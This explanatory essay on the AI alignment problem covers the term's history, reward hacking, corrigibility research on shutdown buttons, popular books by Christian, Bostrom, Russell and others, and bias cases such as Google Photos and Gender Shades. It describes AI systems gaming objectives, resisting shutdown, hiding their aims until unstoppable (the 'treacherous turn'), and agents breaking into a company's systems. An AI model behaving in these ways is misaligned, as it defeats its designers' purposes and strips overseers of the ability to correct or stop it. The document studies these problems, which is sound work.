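# The Alignment Problem: AI Systems That Do Not Do What Their Designers Want, and Why Failures Have Followed Breakthroughs

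## What the alignment problem is and where the phrase came from

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do what people intend when its training or instructions differ from that intent. In an everyday case, a company wants a news feed that informs people, but trains the software to collect clicks and gets a feed full of outrage. Researchers also use the phrase for a much larger worry, that people might build a system too capable to correct and only afterwards discover that they gave it the wrong goal. Popular authors, including Brian Christian in his 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*, have brought the phrase to a wide readership, often in accounts where a notable failure follows an AI breakthrough. How accurate those accounts are depends partly on what counts as an alignment failure, which people who work on the problem do not fully agree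 on.

### How a system gets its behaviour

Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule, but a machine-learning system gets most of its behaviour from training. Its developers start with a model, a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers. They collect training data, the examples the system will learn from, and choose an objective, the quantity that training will maximise or minimise. For a program that sorts photographs, the data might be a million labelled pictures, and the objective might be the model's error in predicting those labels. In each round of training, the model produces an answer, the computer measures the error, and an algorithm changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds the model labels pictures well, but it uses a method that nobody wrote down and that its developers cannot simply read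 off the numbers.

Other systems learn by trial and error. They try an action and receive a reward, a score for how well they are doing, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. Many current systems were trained in both ways. Developers increasingly run them as agents, which take a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal.

Developers shape a system's behaviour only through the data and the objective they choose. This matters because the objective is rarely what people want, since it has to be something a computer can calculate. Nobody can calculate whether an essay is good, so developers settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as points, clicks or approval ratings.

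An AI system is misaligned when it competently does something other than what people intended. A delivery robot that keeps dropping parcels, for example, may have a weak gripper, in which case it cannot do the task. But if its developers scored it on speed, and the fastest way round a corner sometimes sheds a parcel, the robot is misaligned because it is doing the wrong task well. A rough test is whether a more capable system with the same objective would still have the problem. A stronger gripper would fix the first robot, but a better motor would make the second drop more parcels. Real cases are often harder to classify, since what looks like a wrong goal can turn out to be a lack of training data, and developers may not know which it is until they try to fix it.

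### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a short argument that misalignment should be expected by default. He was responding to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) on Edge, a website that publishes exchanges among scientists. Lanier had described the fear of runaway machines as a kind of religion and argued that the real danger was the hardware that acts on the world. In his view, if cheap killer drones get loose, it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them.

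Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that people should be concerned simply about a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, where "quality" means how well the outcomes score on a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that a human designer presumably supplied. That function may not match what people value, which is very hard to pin down. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the solution may be very bad. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, reprinted much of Russell's reply.

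The word "often" is needed because a left-out variable may have no connection with the objective, in which case moving it doesn't improve the score. The problem arises when the variables compete, so that giving up some safety or quiet raises the score a little. Since the left-out variable counts for nothing in the score, the optimiser will give up all of it for any gain.

In an example with invented numbers, the parcel robot has ten speed settings. At setting *v* it carries 12*v* parcels an hour and breaks 0.04*v*³ of them, since breakages rise steeply with speed. Each parcel that arrives whole is worth 1 and each broken one is worth −3, so the true value of an hour's work is 12*v* − 0.16*v*³. The score counts parcels carried but not breakages, so *n* is 2 and *k* is 1.

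| Speed setting | Parcels carried per hour (the score) | Parcels broken per hour | True value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 40 |
| 8 | 96 | 20.5 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 120 | 40 | −40 |

True value peaks at setting 5, but a robot that maximises the score goes to 10, where the score is twice as high and the gain of 40 has become a loss of 40. Up to setting 5, score and value rise together, so an owner whose first robot had a motor that topped out at 5 would have seen nothing wrong with the measure. The measure was flawed from the start, but the flaw became visible only with a better motor. People who study institutions call this effect Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure.

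The obvious fix is to add breakages to the score, and in this example it works: the robot settles at 5. In a real town, the score would omit many other things, such as startled pedestrians, scraped paintwork and worn batteries. Someone would have to weight and measure each one, and measuring usually requires another proxy. If the owner counts breakages by customers' complaints, a robot that leaves crushed parcels where nobody will find them scores as well as one that breaks none. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means scoring highly on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

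Real systems did things their designers didn't intend before the vocabulary of alignment existed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by varying the best scorers. One of the resulting designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

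Russell compared the general predicament to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Food was the variable Midas left out when he asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. The apprentice, by contrast, did want the water he enchanted a broom to fetch, but he could not make the broom stop.

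### Why a wrong objective might be hard to correct

A bad score in a parcel robot is easy to correct, since the owner can switch the robot off and rewrite the score. But Russell's reply contained a second premise. He argued that any sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed in its assigned task. A robot cannot deliver parcels while it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would tend to resist being switched off. The extreme case is loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

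Soares and his co-authors, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, tried to design an agent without this incentive. They called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they studied the simplest case, an agent with an off button. A designer could add to the agent's ordinary goal a fixed reward for shutting down once somebody presses the button. The agent does better by keeping people away from the button if that reward is much lower than what it expects from carrying on, but if the reward is much higher, it does better by getting the button pressed, even by alarming people into pressing it.

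A natural next step is to keep adjusting the payoff so that it is always the same whether or not the button is pressed. This removes the simple incentive to fight over the button, but the agent will not give up even a little payoff to ensure that the machines it builds have working off buttons too. It also takes strange gambles. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The adjustment makes the agent evaluate every plan as though the button will stay unpressed. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values that plan at 10 and chooses it over watching.

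Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory design. Later workshops, whose participants included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, produced no really good idea either, according to *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that real AI systems do not come with a utility function that programmers can set as they like, but they defend the exercise as the equivalent of a physics problem with no air resistance. That seems a fair reason to study a simplified problem, but a weaker basis for predicting how real systems will behave. The mathematics rules out some tidy ways of building a corrigible agent, but leaves open how a system that learned its behaviour from data will act when someone tries to shut it down.

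### Who named it

The idea is much older than the name. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter used "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper about users and artificial agents. MIRI, where Yudkowsky did much of the early work, used the term "Friendly AI" for years. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), preferred "the control problem".

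The present name came into use in 2014, and its origin is disputed. In a reply on Edge that November, Russell used nearly the modern form, writing that researchers would have to "solve the value alignment problem even for relatively unintelligent AI systems". In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit a paper from their own side, "Corrigibility", which they date to 2014, with introducing the term "AI alignment problem". The version in the proceedings of a January 2015 workshop discusses whether a system's interests are "aligned" with its programmers', but it does not contain the phrase "alignment problem", though an earlier draft may have.

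MIRI's research agenda of December 2014 is better evidence for the institute, since its title was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. By one staff member's account, drafts of the agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The same person recalled that Russell had suggested the word to MIRI in conversation earlier that year, but Russell reportedly denied having coined the name when asked at an event. These recollections, some of them second-hand, conflict. The dated documents indicate only that Russell and MIRI began using the word publicly within weeks of each other, and that among the texts whose wording is clear, Russell's is the first to name an "alignment problem".

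They did not mean quite the same thing by it. Russell wanted machines whose goals defer to people. MIRI dropped the word "value" because its researchers thought the work included limiting what a system can do as well as learning what people value. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, still preferred "AI control" in 2016, but by 2018 he had renamed his blog *AI Alignment*. Rohin Shah started a newsletter on alignment in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, took its name that July. Russell never settled on the term, and the subtitle of his *Human Compatible* (2019) uses "the problem of control" instead. But the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, his standard textbook with Peter Norvig, features the alignment problem prominently in its introductory material.

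### Three meanings and one robot

Christiano's 2018 definition is the narrowest in common use: a system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Under this definition, a system that acts on a misunderstood order is mistaken but still aligned. The definition does not depend on whether the operator's aims are decent.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, took up that question in 2020. He pointed out that a system can be aligned with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that these can conflict. Since people disagree about morality, he looked for principles they could still accept as fair.

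The remaining use of *alignment* concerns catastrophe. It belongs to what Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls AI existential safety, the prevention of risks at least as morally grave as human extinction. According to the essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, people invented the term in this sense, to name the technical problem of building a system that people can safely delegate to and trust not to turn against them. That account fits MIRI's early usage better than Russell's, because Russell's sentence was about relatively unintelligent machines.

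The three definitions can disagree about the parcel robot. Suppose its owner collects a fee for every parcel carried, while the senders pay for breakages. The owner knows this and wants setting 10, and the robot runs at 10. It is aligned by Christiano's definition but misaligned by one that also counts the senders' interests, because the damage outweighs the benefit. Someone worried about catastrophe has no objection, since the harm is small and the off switch works. If the robot instead runs at 5 against its owner's orders, it is misaligned by Christiano's definition and aligned by the broader one. If it also blocks the off switch so that it can keep running at 5, someone worried about catastrophe has a serious objection, even though the robot drives well.

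Aligning a system with human values doesn't require a single list of values for everybody. Russell told Noema, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of values to put into the machine. An essay published by Edge describes an alternative called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers a person's reward function from their behavior. For example, a household robot that sees its owner make coffee each morning infers that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, while a robot with a different owner might learn this about tea. The robot learns its owner's preference without adopting it. The method assumes that people's behavior is a good guide to their values, which is doubtful when, for example, someone who wants to quit smoking keeps smoking.

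### What researchers mean in print

Two reviews of the research literature show how unsettled the term remains. For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched for computer-science papers published up to November 2023, screened 734 results and added others from bibliographies. This left 172 papers, of which they analysed 85 in full. They found broad agreement on the general idea, but definitions that were "diverse and often shallow". Some papers treat alignment as a matter of coordinating objective functions, and others state a lofty goal without saying how to reach it. A few give no definition at all, even though the screening was meant to keep only papers that attempted one. The reviewers propose that alignment is an ongoing process between people and machines that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups, which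 would mean that it can never be solved once and for all.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, asked what researchers mean by the "values" in value alignment. They started from four much-cited papers, gathered 576 later ones that cite them, and kept 94 that dealt seriously with the subject. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values. 82% used preferences in place of values, typically choices between two chatbot answers. 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

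The exact percentages may be unreliable. Two people read each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which is not much better than chance given how often the answer was no. The sample is also biased towards preferences because of how it was built. All four starting papers come from the tradition of training models on people's judgements of their output, so papers that cite them were likely to treat preferences as the raw material. A sample that started from moral philosophy or from MIRI's work would look different.

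The finding about whose values count is harder to explain away, since authors in that tradition can still name the people concerned. Smart and colleagues quote one paper that did, by Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. They wrote that they had aligned it with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

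## How popular books tell the story

Popular books about AI often follow the same plot. Researchers make an impressive advance, the new systems do things their designers didn't want, and the author treats the failures as instances of one problem. Some of these claims can be true without the others. A failure may have nothing to do with the advance that came before it, and two failures may have little in common. The authors disagree most about whether the failures are one problem. If they aren't, a single kind of remedy is unlikely to work.

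Brian Christian, an American writer who studied computer science and philosophy, began full-time work on *The Alignment Problem* in 2016. He told Wiblin and Harris (2021) in *#92*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had raised an alarm about the distant future, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) had raised one about algorithms already in use. Christian wanted to write about what people were doing in response.

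### Two alarms

In a 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced Bostrom's warning to two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Russell also used, is that capable systems tend to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their goals are. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more paperclips.

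Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn". A system with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well while people can still switch it off, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do later. He reviewed ways to confine such a system and to shape its goals, and thought confinement could only be temporary. Since nobody can write down everything people value, he looked for ways to have the system work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

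O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, wrote about scoring formulas that were opaque, widely used and harmful to the people they scored. One of her examples is the *U.S. News* ranking of American universities. The magazine couldn't measure the quality of an education, so it used proxies such as test scores and acceptance rates, and it left tuition out of the formula. Universities worked to improve the numbers in the formula, and the ranking gave them no incentive to keep tuition down. Tuition corresponds to the omitted variable in Russell's 2014 argument, but here university administrators did the optimising. O'Neil proposed audits, stronger laws and a professional oath for data scientists.

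Her cases don't fit well with the pattern of failures following breakthroughs, because many of the formulas she describes were too simple for any researcher to have called an advance. They did harm because they affected many people, who could do little about them.

### Christian's single project

Christian defined the alignment problem as how to make sure that machine-learning models reflect our norms and values, understand what we intend "and, above all, do what we want" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *The Alignment Problem*). His book has three parts. "Prophecy" covers systems that learn from examples, "Agency" covers systems that learn from rewards, and "Normativity" covers attempts to teach machines what people value by having them imitate people or infer people's goals from their behaviour.

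In *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian alternates achievements with failures. He follows the history of neural networks with a photo-labelling error at Google and COMPAS, a criminal risk score, and after the successes of reinforcement learning he describes a simulated bicycle that collected points by riding in circles. TechTalks' *Understanding the AI alignment problem*, a review of the book, describes the same pattern across the whole field, with "marvelous feats" and "surprisingly dumb mistakes" at every stage.

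A medical case from "Prophecy" shows why some of these mistakes were not dumb. Researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could be treated at home. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma were low-risk. The correlation was real, but it existed because hospitals considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that they sent those who had it straight to intensive care, where most survived. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, realised that a neural network he had trained on the same data must have learned the same rule, even though the rule was not visible in the network. The team never put the network into use.

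The models were predicting deaths under the care that patients already received, but the doctors needed to know who would die without that care, so more accurate predictions would not have helped.

A simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, which Christian describes in "Agency", has more in common with the parcel robot. The creatures in it inherited fixed likes and dislikes, and learned during their lives how to satisfy them. Many inherited a liking for trees, where they could hide from predators. This worked well while they were still learning to stay near trees, but as they grew older they became so good at it that they never left, ran out of food and starved. By then they had already reproduced, so evolution did not remove the trait.

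Christian's thesis was that problems like these belong to the same project as the safety of advanced AI. He told Wiblin and Harris that researchers want systems to do what people want, whether the system is a parole formula with six adjustable numbers or a language model with 100 billion. When he described the idea to people early in his research, "about half" agreed and half disagreed. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, agreed and thought the problems were closely related even at a technical level. By 2021, Christian believed that more people had come to accept the thesis than had moved away from it. His impression came from conversations with people he had chosen to interview, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

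Mitchell had a different impression a year later. She wrote in her column that there was little overlap between people concerned with immediate harms and those concerned with long-term alignment, and described "something of an AI culture war" between them. The two accounts are compatible, since communities can stay apart while working on related problems.

One of Christian's better examples of the connection is a technique that Facebook took from AI research. He told Wiblin and Harris that Facebook's software once predicted how likely a person was to tap on each notification, considered separately. This wore people out, and some turned notifications off. The company then adopted a type of neural network that the AI laboratory DeepMind had used to play Atari video games. Because the new system also counted future taps, it could learn to withhold some notifications. But its objective was still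 engagement, so the change solved Facebook's problem without necessarily giving users what they wanted.

The thesis seems strongest for cases like this, and for the pneumonia models, where the measure differed from the purpose. It is weaker for Google's photo labels. The TechTalks reviewer blamed those on training data and thought more pictures of people with dark skin could have prevented the error. A larger and better-chosen dataset may be enough to fix such a system, but it would not have kept Ackley and Littman's creatures from starving.

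The thesis also has a problem when people want different things, as the parcel robot's owner and the senders did. Christian recognised this when he compared digital assistants to "butlers who are paid on commission" because they serve both their owner and the company that made them. His definition doesn't specify who "we" are in such cases.

Reviewers mostly admired the book. In the *Wall Street Journal*, David Shaywitz called it nuanced and captivating. In 2024 the *New York Times* put it first in a list of the five best books about AI.

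### What Christian thought later

By then, Christian had become more optimistic about the technical side. He told Hamilton (2024), in the interview *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, that two alignment techniques had proved "more successful than I would have imagined even a couple years ago". One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a chatbot is rewarded for answers the second model predicts people will prefer. The other was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using written principles. He added that nobody knew how well either technique would work on more capable models, and that the question of whose values to use was political.

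The success also made Christian worry about systems that serve only part of a person. He told Wood (2024), in *Brian Christian*, that American users spent roughly five billion minutes a day on TikTok, or by his calculation almost two hundred waking lifetimes. In his view, software had satisfied people's impulses on an enormous scale, although they might want something else when they thought about their lives.

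Christian had meanwhile started a doctorate at Oxford, and part of his research directly tested the link between alignment and fairness. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten reward models, the scoring models that developers use in RLHF. Christian and his colleagues asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every possible one-token answer. A token is a word or part of one, and some models had about 128,000 of them while others had about 256,000.

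Models trained for similar purposes often ranked the answers quite differently. The researchers also found systematically low scores for references to some groups, including "Black people" and "Jews". They suggested this might be an unintended effect of training the models to be harmless. A model that learns to give hateful sentences low scores could plausibly also give low scores to words that often appear in them.

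This is good evidence for the one-project thesis, because a method for making models safer may have created a fairness problem. The evidence is limited, though, because all ten models were open-source, as no major laboratory had released a reward model, and a score for a single word may not predict much about how a chatbot will write a paragraph. Christian, who became a research fellow at Russell's centre in Berkeley in 2026, has kept looking for flaws in how developers score their systems. *Research*, the list of publications on his website, includes one that links the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to a binary performance metric.

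### Disappointment and misdirected competence

Popular accounts often combine two different stories. In one, people expect too much of a system that cannot do its task, like the parcel robot with the weak gripper. In the other, a system does the wrong task well, like the parcel robot scored on speed.

Hiring software provides an example of each. *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a product that judged applicants' personalities from video interviews. A bookshelf in the background could change an applicant's scores, so the software was probably not measuring what its buyers had paid for. Amazon's hiring tool, which the company abandoned in 2018, had the opposite fault. According to TechTalks, it learned from Amazon's past hiring decisions and reproduced their bias against women. The tool imitated those decisions reasonably well,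 but Amazon did not want it to imitate the bias.

If software can't do its job, the buyer should stop using it or wait for a better version, but a better version of Amazon's tool might have reproduced the old bias more faithfully.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly tell the story of disappointment, but they accept that chatbots and image generators are real advances. Their strongest criticism is of software that is supposed to predict what will happen to individuals. In one contest they describe, 160 teams used thousands of facts about each family to predict how children's lives would turn out, and the best models did little better than a simple formula with four variables. If the information needed for a good prediction isn't in the data, a more powerful model cannot find it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend regulation, more scepticism about vendors' claims, and repairs to the overstretched institutions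 that buy such products because they seem efficient.

Two books published in 2019 blamed AI failures on the systems' lack of understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Mitchell argued that image classifiers and translation programs could perform impressively without grasping what the images and sentences meant, and so failed in unexpected ways when conditions changed. She worried more about people trusting machines that weren't intelligent enough than about superintelligence, and she wanted more research on how people form concepts and analogies. In *Rebooting AI*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, required too much data and produced brittle, opaque systems. They proposed combining it with explicit knowledge about time, space and cause.

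Current language models can handle many of the common-sense questions that sceptics used in 2019 to show what machines lacked, so those examples are mostly outdated. But Mitchell's warning about misplaced trust doesn't depend on any particular example, and people have more reason to trust a fluent system than a clumsy one.

Russell, by contrast, sees the danger in AI's competence. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he rejected what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He proposed instead a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour.

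Russell explained the benefit of uncertainty with the example of a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, and the robot treats every value as equally likely. Booking at once is worth the average, 10, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also propose the booking and let her switch it off if she dislikes the idea. There is a 40% chance that she will, for a value of 0, and a 60% chance that she will let it go ahead, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, so the robot does best by leaving her able to switch it off.

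This depends on the owner knowing what she wants and on the robot remaining unsure. A robot that is certain the booking is worth 20 gains nothing by asking, and if it thinks she might refuse by mistake, it does better not to ask. Christian gave Wiblin and Harris an example in which a machine could be right not to defer. A driver reaching for a drink bumps the button that turns off the autopilot, and the car detects that nobody is holding the wheel. If the car handed over control, it might crash. Christian thought it should probably stay in control, though it would then need a good way to tell an accidental press from a deliberate one.

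Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could build Russell's machine with present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what a system will want. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, but people later invented sweeteners that provide none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly odd wants and to kill everyone while satisfying them. They propose an international halt to the development of more capable AI, with monitoring of the computer chips needed to build it.

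The comparison with evolution is imperfect because developers can test a model and retrain it, while evolution involved no inspection of results or planning. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on a system too weak to take over may not show what a stronger one will do, and that nobody would get a second try. The strength of this reply depends on how abruptly systems improve and whether good behaviour in a weaker system carries over to its successors. Some readers also object to the book's title, which Williams (2026), in *Book review*, called hyperbolic.

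### Mitchell's objection to alignment

Mitchell accepted in her Quanta column that machines often do what people say instead of what they mean. One of her examples was a Roomba vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards after its owner connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions with the front bumper. But she disputed that such cases imply a threat to human existence.

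Mitchell objected mainly to the orthogonality thesis. Believers in alignment imagine a machine that surpasses people at every mental task but has no values of its own and needs someone to give it a goal. She argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports this picture. In people, at least, intelligence is closely tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She thought a generally intelligent machine would more likely have to develop its goals through something like an upbringing. Without a better theory of intelligence, she concluded, "we cannot even define the problem, much less find a solution."

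Mitchell also thought that Christian underestimated how hard it is for machines to learn values. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better, and Christian could imagine replacing "backflip" with "helpfulness" or "kindness". She answered that those qualities depend far more on context than a backflip does. People want an assistant to be truthful, for instance, but may also want it to protect someone's privacy or avoid insulting them. A machine would first need humanlike concepts, which she considered the most important open problem in AI.

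Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible, so evidence about how human minds develop bears on it only indirectly. Mitchell also said he assumed superintelligence would come soon, but he had written in his preface that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. In *Human Compatible*, Russell had already answered a related objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the machine might understand them perfectly well and still have no reason to treat them as problems if its objective didn't include them.

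Mitchell's claim goes further than Brooks's, because she doubts that the intelligence could exist without the values. She also holds that goals develop during training and cannot be inserted. Yudkowsky and Soares start from much the same premise and conclude that developers will not get the goals they want. The premise is reassuring only if an artificial upbringing tends to produce humane values, and Mitchell gave no argument that it would.

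Later events supported Christian, at least in part, on learning values from human judgements. Mitchell's column appeared in December 2022, within weeks of the release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained by having people compare answers, much as the earlier researchers had people compare backflips. ChatGPT was useful enough to surprise even Christian. Its usefulness did not show that the models had learned helpfulness as people understand it, since a reward model can only represent the judgements people gave and may represent some of them badly.

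Mitchell's demand for a theory of intelligence also seems too strong. The Roomba's owner didn't need one to see that it was doing the wrong thing. A theory would be more useful for predicting how systems much more capable than any tested so far will behave, and there she has a point about how little anyone knows.

### Books of 2026

Several authors returned to the subject in 2026, including Cory Doctorow, who told the story of disappointment in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. In his terms, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who exists to serve one. According to Insights Magazine's *Centaurs or Idols?*, he argues that AI cannot replace workers as its sellers claim, that employers adopt it to cut costs, and that the founders' talk of existential danger indirectly advertises their products' power. He favours tools that add to what people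 can do.

If Doctorow is right about motives, there is less reason to take the warnings on trust. They could still be true, and Bostrom and Russell published theirs as academics.

In *The God Test*, Robert Wright presents AI as the latest stage in three billion years of growing biological and social complexity, according to *AI*, Scialabba's (2026) review for UnHerd. Wright discusses the paperclip scenario but considers it neither the only nor the most likely route to catastrophe. He wants companies to consult each other and governments to regulate AI nationally and internationally, so that development can slow. In Shapira's interview with him, *AI Dystopia Is Just 8 Years Away*, he stressed social upheaval and said that the outcome could be worse than the Second World War without humanity dying out.

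Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, combines the two stories in *God AI*. He expects machines to become smarter than people, probably within this lifetime, but thinks enthusiasts overrate intelligence and neglect power. A reviewer for The Point (2026) found his explanations clear but thought his longest chapter, on threats that could kill everyone, was the weakest. That chapter focuses on remote dangers and says less about wars and famines that could kill billions. The Point reviewer also complained that Walsh dismisses other people's fears of extinction by linking them to a group of ideologies, without explaining why those fears are wrong if his own are credible. A reviewer for Insights Magazine thought he repeated the industry's claims and then wondered whether they were overstated.

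*AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an excerpt from the book, is about what might happen if someone gave an advanced AI a badly thought-out prompt. In a CNA commentary, *How would AI kill all humans?*, Walsh described the paperclip machine as the perfect execution of a badly specified objective, but ranked this kind of disaster fourth of five dangers by likelihood. Turning the planet into factories would need planning permission, he argued, and campaigners would fight it in the courts. He ranked first the possibility that people would destroy their own society, with AI speeding up the process through job losses and misinformation.

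Walsh's argument usefully corrects stories in which intelligence works like magic, but he assumes that the machine would have to act in the open. In Bostrom's scenario, the machine hides its aims until nobody can stop it. Walsh gives another reason for caution in his own book, where he warns that AI is becoming so embedded in other systems that people may no longer be able to simply switch it off.

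## Image labels and word vectors

The Google photo-labelling error that Christian described came three years after the advance that made such software practical. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and a photograph counted as an error only if all five were wrong. The network, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

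Krizhevsky and his colleagues described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers and five convolutional layers, which slid small filters across the picture and recorded where each one matched. Most earlier entrants had designed such filters by hand, but AlexNet learned its filters from more than a million labelled pictures. Graphics chips had made this training fast enough to be worth trying.

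Training pushed the network to give the correct label a high probability, on average, across all the pictures. That objective penalizes mistaking a person for an animal no more than mistaking one breed of terrier for another. The average can also hide a high error rate on a small group of pictures. If a model mislabels 30% of one kind of picture that makes up 2% of the data, and 1% of the rest, its overall error is still below 1.6%.

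### A label that Google removed

Google launched its Photos app in May 2015, as The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) reported. The app sorted people's pictures into folders such as "dogs" or "birthday party". That June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, found a folder labelled "gorillas". According to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, the folder held more than 80 photographs he had taken of a Black friend at a concert.

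Alciné complained on Twitter. Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied that the error was "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) quoted his reply alongside the company's apology.

Google's lasting fix was to stop using the label. In January 2018 Tom Simonite of Wired loaded tens of thousands of pictures into the app and searched for animals. It found many species but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed it had blocked those words. Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of the New York Times ran a smaller test in 2023 and found that Google's app still returned no gorillas, and neither did Apple's. Google told them that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm.

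Google went eight years without a better fix than blocking the word. Two former employees told Grant and Hill that the company had trained the system on too few pictures of Black people, which the TechTalks reviewer of Christian's book also suspected. More pictures would presumably have made the mistake rarer, but an app that makes it once in a million photographs would still make it a thousand times in a billion. Google wanted it never to happen, but nobody had put that requirement into the system's objective. Blocking the word nearly met the requirement, but it also left the app unable to find gorillas in photographs taken at a zoo.

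### Who the average left out

A company that tests its software on the same kinds of pictures it trained on may miss such a gap. One standard set of celebrity faces was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white, and researchers had reported 97.35% accuracy on it without breaking the figure down by race or sex. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) gave this example in *Gender Shades* to explain why they built their own test set.

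They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their many women legislators and range of skin colour. A dermatologist graded each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the others darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial products that classify faces as male or female.

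| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

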